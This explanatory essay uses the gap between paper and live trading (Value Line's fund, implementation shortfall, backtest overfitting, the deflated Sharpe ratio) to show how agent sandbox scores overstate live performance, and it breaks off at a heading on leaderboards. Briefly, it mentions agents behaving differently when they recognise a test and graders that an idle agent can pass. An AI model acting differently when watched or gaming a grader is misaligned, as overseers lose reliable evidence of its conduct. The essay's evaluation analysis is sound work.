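# What the gap between paper and live trading teaches about testing AI agents in sandboxes

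## What paper trading and agent sandboxes leave out

Paper trading is trading at current market prices with simulated money. Investors use it, along with tests on past prices, to judge a strategy before they put money into it, but strategies usually earn less once the money is real. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as looking up an order, writing to a customer and moving money. Similarly, developers mostly try an agent first in a sandbox, a simulated setting where its actions have no outside effect, and someone then has to decide how far to trust the result. Traders and economists have studied the gap between simulated and real trading results since the 1980s. Much of what they learned about its causes also applies to agents, though markets differ from most workplaces in ways that affect how to measure the gap.

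### The Value Line case

The Value Line Investment Survey, an American research service, ranks about 1,700 stocks for "timeliness", from 1 (likely to beat the market) to 5 (likely to lag it). Value Line also runs a mutual fund that invests real money. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) compared the fund with a paper portfolio of the top-ranked stocks. From 1979 to 1991, the paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the fund 16.1%.

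A return is what an investment gains over a period, dividends included, as a percentage of its starting value. Returns compound, so a gap of ten percentage points a year widens over time. At those rates, $100 grows in thirteen years to about $2,060 on paper and about $700 in the fund. *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) gave its name to this kind of difference, the return of the paper portfolio minus the return of the real one.

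Leinweber attributes the Value Line shortfall to the cost of carrying out the trades. A paper portfolio buys at the moment of decision, halfway between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, and pays no commission or tax. A real fund has to find a seller, and the teaching slides *Many a slip between the cup and the lip!* list the costs involved: the broker's commission, usually the smallest part; the spread between the dealer's two prices; market impact, the price movement caused by the trader's own orders; and the cost of waiting, since the price may rise beyond what the buyer will pay. Value Line's fund deliberately traded slightly after publication to avoid getting ahead of the newsletter's subscribers, which gave them a chance to push the price up before it bought.

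It is harder to say how much of the ten points came from trading costs. Leinweber describes the fund as making the same trades that the newsletter recommended, but CBS News' *The Value Line Enigma* raises the possibility that Value Line's funds did not follow the rankings exactly. It adds that a fund has operating expenses, which a list of recommendations does not. The fund did stray from the rankings in a later period. Opdyke and Kim (2004), in *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund*, reported that the ranking system gained nearly 76% over the five years to December 2003 while the fund lost 19%, and that the fund's managers had been buying stocks ranked as low as 3. An independent fund that bought the hundred top-ranked stocks each week gained 12.4% between June 2003 and September 2004, while Value Line's fund gained 3.1%.

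A gap between paper and real trading records can come from trading costs or from a difference in strategy, so the figure for 1979 to 1991 is probably best read as an upper limit on trading costs. Agent tests have the same problem. If a company tests an agent with one set of tools, then launches it with tighter permissions and a manager who approves large payments, the test and launch results are for different systems.

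Value Line is famous because its gap was so wide, which makes it a poor guide to the usual size. Research Affiliates' *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return* (2017) compares what many mutual funds earned from factors between 1991 and 2016 with what paper portfolios showed. Factors are broad sources of return, such as the market as a whole or the tendency of cheap stocks to do well. For the market and for cheap stocks, real returns were half the paper figure or less. For momentum, which means buying what has recently risen, investors got nothing. Those figures include managers' fees and missed trades as well as trading costs.

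The shortfall also varies between strategies. Damodaran (2010), a finance professor at New York University, argued that the strategies that look best on paper are often the most exposed to trading costs. One of his examples is buying the stocks that had lost the most over the previous year, which did very well on paper over the next five. Almost all of the extra return came from stocks that had dropped below a dollar. The spread alone on those stocks was 20–25% of the price, according to the passage reprinted by the investing blog Greenbackd, so hardly anyone could have collected that return. Ranking strategies by their paper results therefore tends to favor those with high trading costs that the results leave out.

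Investors seldom look at return alone, because a high average can come with large swings. They usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which Ennis, in a study of large public pension funds, describes as the return above the risk-free rate (roughly what safe government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of the return, or volatility. Suppose safe debt pays 4%. A volatile strategy that averages 10% with a volatility of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and a steady one that averages 8% with a volatility of 4% has a ratio of 1. If trading costs take two percentage points a year off each return, the volatile strategy's ratio falls by a third, to 0.33, and the steady one's falls by half, to 0.5.

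### From recorded data to live use

A trading strategy normally goes through a backtest, then paper trading, then live trading. A backtest runs the strategy on past prices. It is quick and can cover decades, including crashes, but whoever wrote the strategy usually knew roughly how prices moved in those decades. In paper trading, the writer can't know the prices in advance because they haven't happened yet. Paper trading also shows whether the data arrive on time and whether the strategy produces orders that a broker could act on. However, it is much slower than a backtest, because collecting a year of evidence takes a year.

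Greenbackd points out that neither method shows how the trader's own buying and selling affects the price, because no order reaches the market. Only live trading can show that. In live trading, orders go through at whatever price the other side will accept, or fail to go through, and a person watching real losses may lose their nerve and drop the rule.

Value Line's record is closer to paper trading than to a backtest, because the firm published its rankings before anyone knew the returns that followed. Hindsight should have been mostly out of the picture, and the ten points went missing anyway. (Perhaps not entirely out of it: *An Examination of Value Line's Long Term Projections* attributes the rankings' spectacular past either to their overlap with other known market patterns or to data mining, the habit of searching old records until something fits.)

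Agents can be tested in similar stages. Recorded tasks correspond to the backtest. The tester takes, say, a thousand old customer requests with known right answers and compares the agent's output with them. In an interactive sandbox, the agent acts over many steps, its actions change a simulated database, and a user simulator (a language model playing the customer) replies. This can expose an agent that starts well but loses track of the task on the sixth step, which a recorded task with a single answer will not. Live use then involves real customers and real money.

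Paper trading is only a loose match for a sandbox. It uses the real market, but the simulated trades don't affect that market. A sandbox does react to the agent, but the tester has made up the reactions. The closest equivalent to paper trading for an agent would be to give it live requests and log the actions it would take, without carrying them out. That log would cover real customers but not their reactions to the agent, which a sandbox can only simulate, so a good result in one test does not make up for skipping the other.

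### What a refund sandbox has to invent

An online shop might want an agent to handle refunds. The agent would read the customer's message, look up the order, check the policy, and then pay the refund, refuse it or hand the case to a person. To test the agent safely, the shop would build a sandbox from old orders, a fake payment system and a user simulator, each of which would contain guesses.

Most obviously, the shop's customers are simulated. When an agent asks for a photo of a broken lamp, a simulated customer sends it in the next message, while a real one might send a photo of the wrong lamp, get angry, or stop replying for a week. A few real customers lie, and will tell others which story worked. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated users with real ones on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers. The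 simulated users asked more questions and were politer than real people. Even with the agent unchanged, its success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

Sandboxes also simulate the effects of actions. In a sandbox, a refund always changes one number in one database. A live payment system sometimes fails to respond, and an agent that tries again may issue the refund twice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use a scheme from robotics to classify such differences. In live use, the agent may see different inputs, have different tools to choose from, get different responses to its actions, or face a different standard of success. They recommend building timeouts and incomplete responses into the sandbox, though this helps only with failures the tester has thought of.

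A sandbox holds some conditions fixed. If the shop's old requests are all in English, it will test the agent only in English. Liu and colleagues cite a multilingual test in which models understood the request and picked the right tool, but then filled in its fields in the customer's language when the software accepted only English values. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases when the requests were in English and 28.5% when the same requests were in Chinese, while Qwen3-Next-80B went from 5.5% to 46.5%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The reversal is worrying because a shop that chose on the English score would have picked the model that did far worse on requests in Chinese. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every agent's score would not have changed that choice.

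Sandboxes also mostly leave out the passage of time. A test case ends once the conversation is over and the grader has checked the database. In a real shop, a customer's bank may reverse the payment weeks later, after the agent has already refunded the same order. The shop's policy may also change in November, before the Christmas returns arrive in January.

A sandbox also tends to set costs at zero, such as fees for running the model, staff time on the cases the agent hands over, and bank charges. Liu and colleagues argue that agents tend to overfit to accuracy and ignore delay and expense. They also cite tests that disturbed one part of the setting at a time. Performance fell most when the tests tampered with costs and rewards.

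Nobody in a sandbox has anything at stake. A simulated customer does not need $80 by Friday, and no fraudster earns a living by finding the agent's weaknesses. The agent itself may also behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested.

Together, these omissions can bias which agent the shop picks, much as Damodaran described for trading strategies. An agent that refunds readily will look excellent in the sandbox, and may well rank first, because the simulated customers are honest and the refunds use no real money.

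### Being able, being worth it, doing no harm

The shop could use one sandbox score to argue that the agent can handle refunds, that using it will be profitable, or that it will do no harm. Each claim needs its own discount, the correction that turns a sandbox result into an estimate for live use, because the gap between sandbox and live results can differ in size, and even in direction, from one claim to another.

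The claim about ability depends on what Caban calls predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts performance in live use. In the τ-Bench comparison, simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. The grading can also be at fault. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the grader checks only the final state of the records and the right outcome is to leave them unchanged. With such a grader, an agent that did nothing would also score well in a refund sandbox full of requests that the shop should refuse.

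Whether an agent is worth using is a separate question, as Value Line's record shows. By the firm's own figures, which Opdyke and Kim report, its top-ranked stocks gained nearly 1,300% from the end of 1988 to the middle of 2004, against 311% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The rankings apparently did identify better stocks. But over the fifteen years to June 1999, the Value Line fund returned 17.14% a year, less than the 19.06% from a fund that simply held the S&P 500, according to CBS News.

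A much smaller drop in accuracy can do the same to the refund agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each request it handles correctly saves the shop $5 and each mistake costs $25 to fix. At 90% correct, as in the sandbox, the agent earns the shop $2.00 per request. At 84%, it earns 20 cents, a tenth as much, and below about 83% the shop loses money. Sandboxes can also understate the agent's value, since none of them record whether customers who get an answer at midnight come back and buy more.

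Harm depends far more on the worst cases than on the average. A mistake that an agent makes once in 5,000 requests will probably not appear in a sandbox of 500 tasks, but a shop with 10,000 requests a month will see it about twice a month. Some harms cannot occur in a sandbox because it contains nothing to damage. For example, an agent cannot leak another customer's bank details if the fake payment system holds none. Public benchmarks have similar gaps. Caban cites an analysis that found that none of 194,955 benchmark questions covered an AI system's capacity to evade human oversight or copy itself.

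A sandbox can also make an agent look more dangerous than it will be. Testers who fill it with fraudsters will see more bad payouts per hundred requests than the shop would. The shop's real payment system may also block refunds larger than the original order, which the sandbox's fake one allowed.

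## Account for the whole difference between sandbox and live results

A shop whose agent earns less in live use than in the sandbox needs to know what accounts for the difference. Traders divide implementation shortfall, Perold's name for the gap between paper and real returns, into execution cost, fees and opportunity cost, which together add up to the whole gap. Execution cost is the difference between the price at the moment of decision and the price the trader paid. Opportunity cost is the profit missed on trades the trader wanted but never completed.

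### One order, worked through

Suppose an investor decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00 but gets only 700, at an average of $50.40, and pays $35 in fees. The price ends at $52. On paper, 1,000 shares gained $2 each, or $2,000. In reality, 700 shares gained $1.60 each, or $1,120, which leaves $1,085 after fees and a shortfall of $915.

| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 700 shares × $0.40 | $280 |
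| Fees | broker's charge | $35 |
| Opportunity cost | 300 shares × $2.00 | $600 |
| Total | $2,000 − $1,085 | $915 |

Nearly two-thirds of the shortfall comes from shares the investor never bought. A log of completed trades leaves them out and would put the cost of this order at $315. A manager who relies on that log could increase the shortfall by trying to cut the $280. Telling the trader to hold out for a better price would probably leave even more shares unbought the next time a price rises.

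Missed trades sometimes save money. If the price had fallen to $48, the paper portfolio would have lost $2,000 and the real one $1,715, because the investor would have avoided the loss on 300 shares. Estimating the average effect of missed trades therefore takes many orders. But if the strategy picks stocks well, the shares it misses will rise more often than they fall.

The split also depends on when measurement starts. AnalystPrep's *Measurement and Determination of Cost of Trade* credits Wagner (1991) with a later version of the method that counts delay separately. Suppose the price had already risen to $50.25 when the order reached the market. Then $175 of the $280 came from the delay, and a trader who measured from the arrival price would report an execution cost of only $105.

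Sometimes nobody could have traded at the paper price. In a teaching example by Hasbrouck (2018), a strategy on paper buys at a closing price of $22 and sells at a closing price of $24. By the time anyone knows a closing price, the auction that set it is over. The real trades happen at $22.10 and $23.80, so the profit is $1.70 instead of $2.00.

Leinweber examined 13,651 share purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that a large American pension fund made in 1991. Every order was eventually completed, some of them 21 trading days after the decision, so there was no opportunity cost. Small orders, which everyone had thought were too easy to worry about, caused a disproportionate share of the costs. The same could easily happen with an agent if staff review the large refunds and approve the small ones without checking them.

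### What whole investment styles lose

An investor can look up the decision price for a single order. Nobody has records of these prices for every fund that follows a given style, so researchers usually infer the shortfall from the funds' results.

Patton and Weller (2018), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, used 4,267 American mutual funds from 1970 to 2016 to measure the whole difference between paper and live returns. Some funds lean heavily toward a factor such as momentum, and others hardly at all. If momentum is profitable in practice, the funds that lean toward it should earn more than the rest. Patton and Weller estimated how much more they earned, before fees, and compared it with what paper portfolios of stocks earned for the same lean. For momentum, the funds' extra return was 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points a year lower than on paper, which removed most of the paper profit.

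About half of that gap arose because the funds couldn't sell short, that is, borrow a stock and sell it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. On paper, a momentum strategy means buying recent winners and selling recent losers short. A fund that can't sell short can carry out only the first half, like the investor who never got the last 300 shares.

Research Affiliates used a similar method on 5,323 funds. Its figures for value (buying cheap stocks) show a smaller gap between paper and live returns than its summary suggests. Managers captured 2.2 of the 3.6 percentage points a year available on paper, or about 60%, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

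| Shortfall, percentage points a year | Patton and Weller, before fees | Research Affiliates, after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 7.2 to 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Value | 2.6 to 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Small companies | about 0 | −0.7 (funds did better than paper) |
| Market as a whole | about 0 | 4.2 |

The two studies disagree most about the market as a whole because of the benchmark Research Affiliates used. It compared the funds with the return on stocks minus the return on cash. But stocks that swing more than the market have long earned less than their extra risk would imply, even on paper. When the researchers switched to a benchmark built from high-swing and low-swing stocks, the shortfall of about four points became a surplus of 1.6 points. Most of the apparent loss came from a paper figure that was too high. A sandbox score can likewise be too high if the test measures an easier job than the one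 the agent will do.

Johansson, Sabbatucci and Tamoni (2025), in *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors*, used large mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) to build versions of the factors that an investor could hold. These returned 2% to 4% a year less than the paper versions. Trading costs and the fees for borrowing stocks explained 58% of the difference. They attribute the rest to opportunity cost, because investors who avoid expensive trades end up with a different portfolio from the one on paper. But this part is a remainder, so it also includes any errors in the estimates of trading costs and borrowing fees.

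Records of actual trades show lower costs than earlier academic studies had estimated. Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2012), in *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, studied $721 billion of live stock trades that one large money manager made between 1998 and 2011. The records showed both the trade the manager's model called for and the one that took place, so they could compute the shortfall directly. It averaged 13 basis points, or 0.13% of the amount traded, about a tenth of the earlier estimates. Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz (2018), in *Trading Costs*, repeated the exercise with $1.7 trillion of trades and again found costs about a tenth of what earlier studies had suggested. Alpha Architect's *The best research paper ever written on trading costs* adds that their cost model nearly matched what index funds actually pay to trade, while older models gave figures several times too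 high.

These figures are per dollar traded, whereas the fund studies report losses per year. A strategy that replaces all its holdings twice a year trades four dollars for every dollar invested, since each replacement takes a sale and a purchase. At 13 basis points, trading costs the strategy about half a percent a year. At ten times that rate, it would lose more than 5% a year.

Differences in who was trading probably explain much of the disagreement. The manager in these records could sell short and used software that split large orders into small ones and waited for sellers to come to it. It usually finished an order within a day. Two of the three researchers worked at the investment firm AQR and the third consulted for it, so they had a stake in showing that such strategies work. Patton and Weller regard data from a single selected firm as a lower limit on what others pay to trade, and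 accept that some groups of funds may profit from momentum even though the typical fund does not.

Costs also depend on how the trader places orders. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025) estimated costs of only 17 to 41 basis points a year for portfolios based on company accounts, if the trader sends each order to the closing auction or the ordinary market, whichever is cheaper.

The cost of trading momentum therefore varies by firm. A skilled firm may keep much of the paper return while an ordinary fund keeps none. An agent's shortfall will likewise depend on the company that runs it, so results from a vendor's best customer are a poor guide to what a small company should expect.

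### The refund agent's account

An agent's account needs five lines: work people accept, work someone has to redo, time spent checking, unfinished work, and damage. The refund shop from the earlier example saved $5 on each request the agent handled correctly and paid $25 to fix each mistake. In the sandbox, the agent got 900 of 1,000 requests right, which would save the shop $2,000 after the cost of fixing the other 100.

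Suppose 1,000 live requests then arrive. The agent never finishes 200 of them, because the customer stops replying or the agent hands the case to a person. It gets 700 of the other 800 right. Staff check 200 finished cases at $1.50 each, and the shop loses $150 because the agent paid a refund twice.

| Line | Sandbox | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Work accepted, at $5 | 900 requests: $4,500 | 700 requests: $3,500 |
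| Work redone, at $25 | 100 requests: −$2,500 | 100 requests: −$2,500 |
| Checking time | $0 | −$300 |
| Work never finished | none | 200 requests: $0 |
| Damage | $0 | −$150 |
| Total | $2,000 | $550 |

The shop has lost nearly three-quarters of the value it expected, yet a typical dashboard would look fine. The agent made 100 mistakes in each column, and its accuracy on finished requests was 87.5% live, against 90% in the sandbox.

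That small drop in accuracy accounts for $600 of the $1,450 shortfall, because the 800 finished requests earned $1,000 instead of the $1,600 they would have earned at the sandbox average of $2.00 each. The 200 unfinished requests would have earned another $400 at that rate. Checking and damage account for the remaining $450.

Unfinished work can also save money, just as the investor avoided a loss by failing to buy shares before they fell. If the agent hands over requests it would have got wrong, the shop avoids a $25 mistake each time. To check whether this happens, the shop could have staff note what the agent was about to do in a sample of these cases.

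To do this, the shop needs a list of requests recorded as they arrive, much as the money manager's records included the trades it meant to make. A list of the agent's closed cases would omit the 200 unfinished ones. Staff time is usually recorded in a different system from the agent's log, so someone has to combine the two. The shop should also keep updating the account for some weeks to include late complaints and reversed payments.

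### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Software offers unusually good evidence on the first two lines because open-source projects already have maintainers, who accept or reject changes to the code. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark contains 500 real problems from twelve such projects. For each problem, the agent writes a patch and an automated grader runs tests on it.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to judge the same patches. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest from September 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

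Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. On that scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader. About half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review. Without the correction for the reviewers' strictness, the gap would have been 35 points.

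Some patches failed only on code quality, such as a style that didn't match the rest of the project. Others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Some of these failures are presumably much more serious than others. A maintainer might tidy up a clumsy patch in minutes, whereas one that leaves the bug in place may take more time than it saves. All of these patches passed the grader, so its results don't distinguish between them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems, 61 and 60 out of 95, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

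Since the patches stayed the same and only the judge changed, the study isolates the standard of success as one cause of the gap between sandbox and live results. The test still differed from live use, because the maintainers worked on private copies of old code and no patch went into a real project. The agents also had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

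Subtracting 24 points from every coding score would also be a mistake. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also warns that some tests check for one particular solution, so they may reject others that work. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 cases, so it probably didn't affect the result much.

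It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4 points a year and could easily be due to chance.

### More code, but few extra releases

A patch that passes review still has to be released before people can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared their work over the following months. Commits (saved batches of changes) rose by up to 180%, while releases (finished versions that go out to users) rose by 30%.

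Those two figures don't cover the same tools. The 180% includes agents that work on their own, but the 30% leaves them out because they can't publish a release themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than releases did. The effect of agents that work alongside the developer shows where the gains shrink:

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
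| Commits | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do. Writing code became much faster, but someone still had to review it, test it and decide when to publish. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort, so even an unlimited supply would raise releases only so far. The refund shop could have the same problem. If the agent sends 100 large refunds a day to a manager who can approve 40, 60 customers wait. A sandbox that approves every refund instantly would not show this queue.

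Checking and repairs can also take up the time that an agent saves. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers. Demirer and colleagues put the slowdown at 19%, and cite other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. Scientific American describes studies in which developers released more software with AI but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after the code went live. It also cites a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which more than 80% said that AI had made them more productive. Recorded hours are therefore better evidence of time saved than people's own impressions.

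The GitHub study has no sandbox, so it can't show how far a test score overstates live performance. It does show that the unit of measurement matters a great deal. A coding test that counts finished patches measures something near the middle of that table, and a company's releases will grow more slowly than its patches.

The difference between 180% and 30% doesn't measure wasted work either, because releases may have grown larger and AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job. Multiplying METR's discount by this one would count rejected work twice, since releases already reflect any patches that reviewers turned down.

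Even counting releases may not go far enough. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may already have users when it is released.

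A company may reduce this part of the shortfall without a better agent. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026), Demirer suggested moving people and resources to the end of the process, to merge, release and maintain software. If that works, a shortfall measured in the first months of live use will overstate the later one.

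## Correct for the number of attempts behind the best score

The refund shop's account started from a sandbox score of 90%. If the shop had tried twenty versions of the agent and kept the best, that score was probably too high even before any real customer wrote in. A test score depends on both ability and luck, since the same agent would do a little better or worse on another hundred tasks. The version with the highest score has usually had good luck, which won't carry over to live use. This effect is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

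In an old fraud, an adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a stock will rise and the other half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser writes again only to the 5,120 who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) use this story in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* to explain backtest overfitting, which means adjusting a trading rule until it fits chance patterns in past prices. A researcher who tries thousands of rules on the same prices and reports only the best can fool investors in the same way without meaning to.

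### How good the best of many looks

Suppose a researcher tests N trading rules that have no skill at all, so that the true Sharpe ratio of each is zero. Over one year, their measured annual Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the highest of them:

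E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ (about 0.577) and e (about 2.718) are mathematical constants. Z⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve with a fraction p of the outcomes below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For ten rules the formula gives 1.57, so the best of ten worthless rules will typically look excellent after a year. It gives 2.53 for 100 rules and about 3.26 for 1,000, so the first few attempts add the most.

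Over a backtest of y years, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone shrinks by a factor of √y. With five years of data and 45 rules, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, and weighting them by 0.42 and 0.58 gives 2.24. Dividing by √5, which is also 2.24, gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1. This matches the steady strategy in the earlier example, even though the rules earn nothing on average. With only two years of data, seven rules are enough to reach 1.

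Researchers can reach 45 variants quickly, because a rule with just seven yes-or-no settings has 128. However, the formula assumes that the variants are independent, and most are not. A rule that buys on the 6th of the month holds nearly the same positions as one that buys on the 7th, so luck affects their returns in much the same way. Forty-five variants of one idea may amount to only a handful of independent attempts.

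Bailey, Ger and colleagues built an online demonstration that shows the effect on random prices, which no rule can predict. It searches for the best day of the month to trade, how long to hold and when to cut losses, then tries the winning rule on new random prices. Over 400 runs, the winning rules' Sharpe ratios centered on 0.9 in the search and on zero on the new prices. Half of those runs each tried 55,000 combinations on ten simulated years of prices. By the formula, the best of that many independent rules would have a ratio of about 1.35. The 0.9 is probably lower because the rules overlapped.

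In real markets, the trading rule with the best past score can go on to lose money, not just break even. Bailey and colleagues show that if prices tend to return to an earlier level, the rule that gained most from a temporary rise will tend to lose when the rise reverses. In sandbox tasks, earlier outcomes seldom affect later ones this way, so a lucky agent's score should fall back to its true success rate and stay there.

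### What happened to strategies chosen on backtests

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these algorithms using at least six months of market data from after they were finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later results.

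Other features of the backtest predicted better, including volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the algorithm hedged (held positions whose risks partly cancelled out). A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variance. The researchers also found that the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short, which is what selection bias would produce.

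The 2.5% figure makes backtests look slightly worse than they are. Over six months, luck alone can move an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 in either direction, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted the later results poorly. But short records can't explain why volatility predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did, or why extra backtesting was associated with a larger gap.

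Professional strategies have also done much worse live than in their backtests. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and sold to clients. They chose the ones with enough data from a database of about 3,000, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median fall was 73%. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) adds that only 18 of the 215 matched or beat their backtests, and that 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio live.

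The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Selection would explain this well, because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust and each combination tried is another attempt. But complex strategies may also cost more to trade.

Selection could in principle account for the whole 73% fall. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, and over that period luck typically moves a Sharpe ratio by about 0.3. A fall from 1.20 to 0.31 is roughly what a bank would see if it had picked the best of 300 independent and equally good variants. No outsider knows how many the banks tried. Markets also changed, and other investors may have crowded into the same trades. Some strategies changed too. Alpha Architect notes that the ones meant to profit from cheap stocks leaned clearly toward such stocks in the backtest but not live. The 73% is therefore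 a poor estimate of selection bias alone.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a test that takes the number of attempts into account. It compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with what the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to show. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Count the independent attempts, N, and measure the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
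2. Multiply that standard deviation by the expected maximum for N attempts. The result, SR₀, is the bar to beat.
3. Subtract SR₀ from the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR.
4. Divide the difference by the margin of error in SR. This is smaller for a long record and larger for a strategy with occasional heavy losses.
5. Look up the result on a bell curve to turn it into a probability.

As a formula, with Φ for the bell-curve lookup and T for the number of returns:

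DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Skewness is negative when the most extreme returns are mostly losses, and kurtosis is high when extreme days are common. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so they must be daily if the returns are daily.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) works through a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, the best of 100 attempts. The attempts' Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71. Multiplying that standard deviation by 2.53 gives an annual bar of 1.79. In daily terms, the strategy scored 0.157 against a bar of 0.113. Its returns had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, so the margin of error was about 0.035. The strategy cleared the bar by 1.28 margins of error, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90. If this had been the only attempt, the bar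 would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would have been above 0.9999.

A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio only equaled the bar would score this well about 10% of the time. It doesn't mean that this strategy has a 10% chance of earning nothing, as the post concludes. That chance also depends on how many good strategies were in the pool, and it could be much higher than 10% if nearly all the ideas people try are bad.

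Many strategies fall well short of 0.90. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, so chance alone could easily have produced it. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2015) instead uses the number of attempts to calculate a percentage cut to the Sharpe ratio, which is larger for middling ratios than for high ones.

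### Twenty versions of one agent

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a developer tests twenty configurations of an agent on 100 tasks each, and every configuration has a true success rate of 70%. The standard deviation of each score due to chance is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean (the approximation gives 1.90). The best score will be near 78.6%, but the same configuration will average 70% on the next hundred tasks.

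For the refund shop, an error of this size could determine whether the agent is worth using. If all twenty versions were truly right 84% of the time, the best score among them would be a little over 90%. At the shop's costs, the drop from that score to 84% removes nine-tenths of what the agent earns.

This calculation assumes each version's luck is independent. If all twenty are tested on the same 100 tasks, an easy batch will raise every score together, so less of the winner's lead over the others is due to luck. All twenty will still look better than they are.

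Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, because some versions are usually better than others. How much of its lead is real depends on how widely the scores spread. If the scores of twenty separately tested versions have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, luck explains all of the spread and the developer learns very little from the ranking. If the standard deviation is 6.5 points, about half the variance comes from real differences, and the developer can expect about half of the winner's lead over the average to last.

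An agent also has no natural equivalent of the worthless trading rule with a Sharpe ratio of zero, so it is more useful to compare the best version with the average of all the versions tried. In the 70% example, a top score of 78% is no reason to think that version is better than the rest.

A developer who tries every combination of five prompt wordings, two sets of tools and two models has made twenty attempts, though developers seldom think of it that way. Agents also give different answers when they repeat a task, so a developer who runs a test three times and reports the best run has added more attempts. A vendor selects again if it tests its agent on ten benchmarks and advertises the most flattering result without showing the shop the other nine.

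Some selection happens before the first test. The winner of Quantopian's first contest said on the site's forum that they had chosen their stocks by searching the web for lists of the best performers over the backtest period. The algorithm did very well during the month of the contest and then did very badly. Counting its backtests would have missed most of the selection, because whoever compiled the lists had already done it.

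### Leaderboards and automated searches

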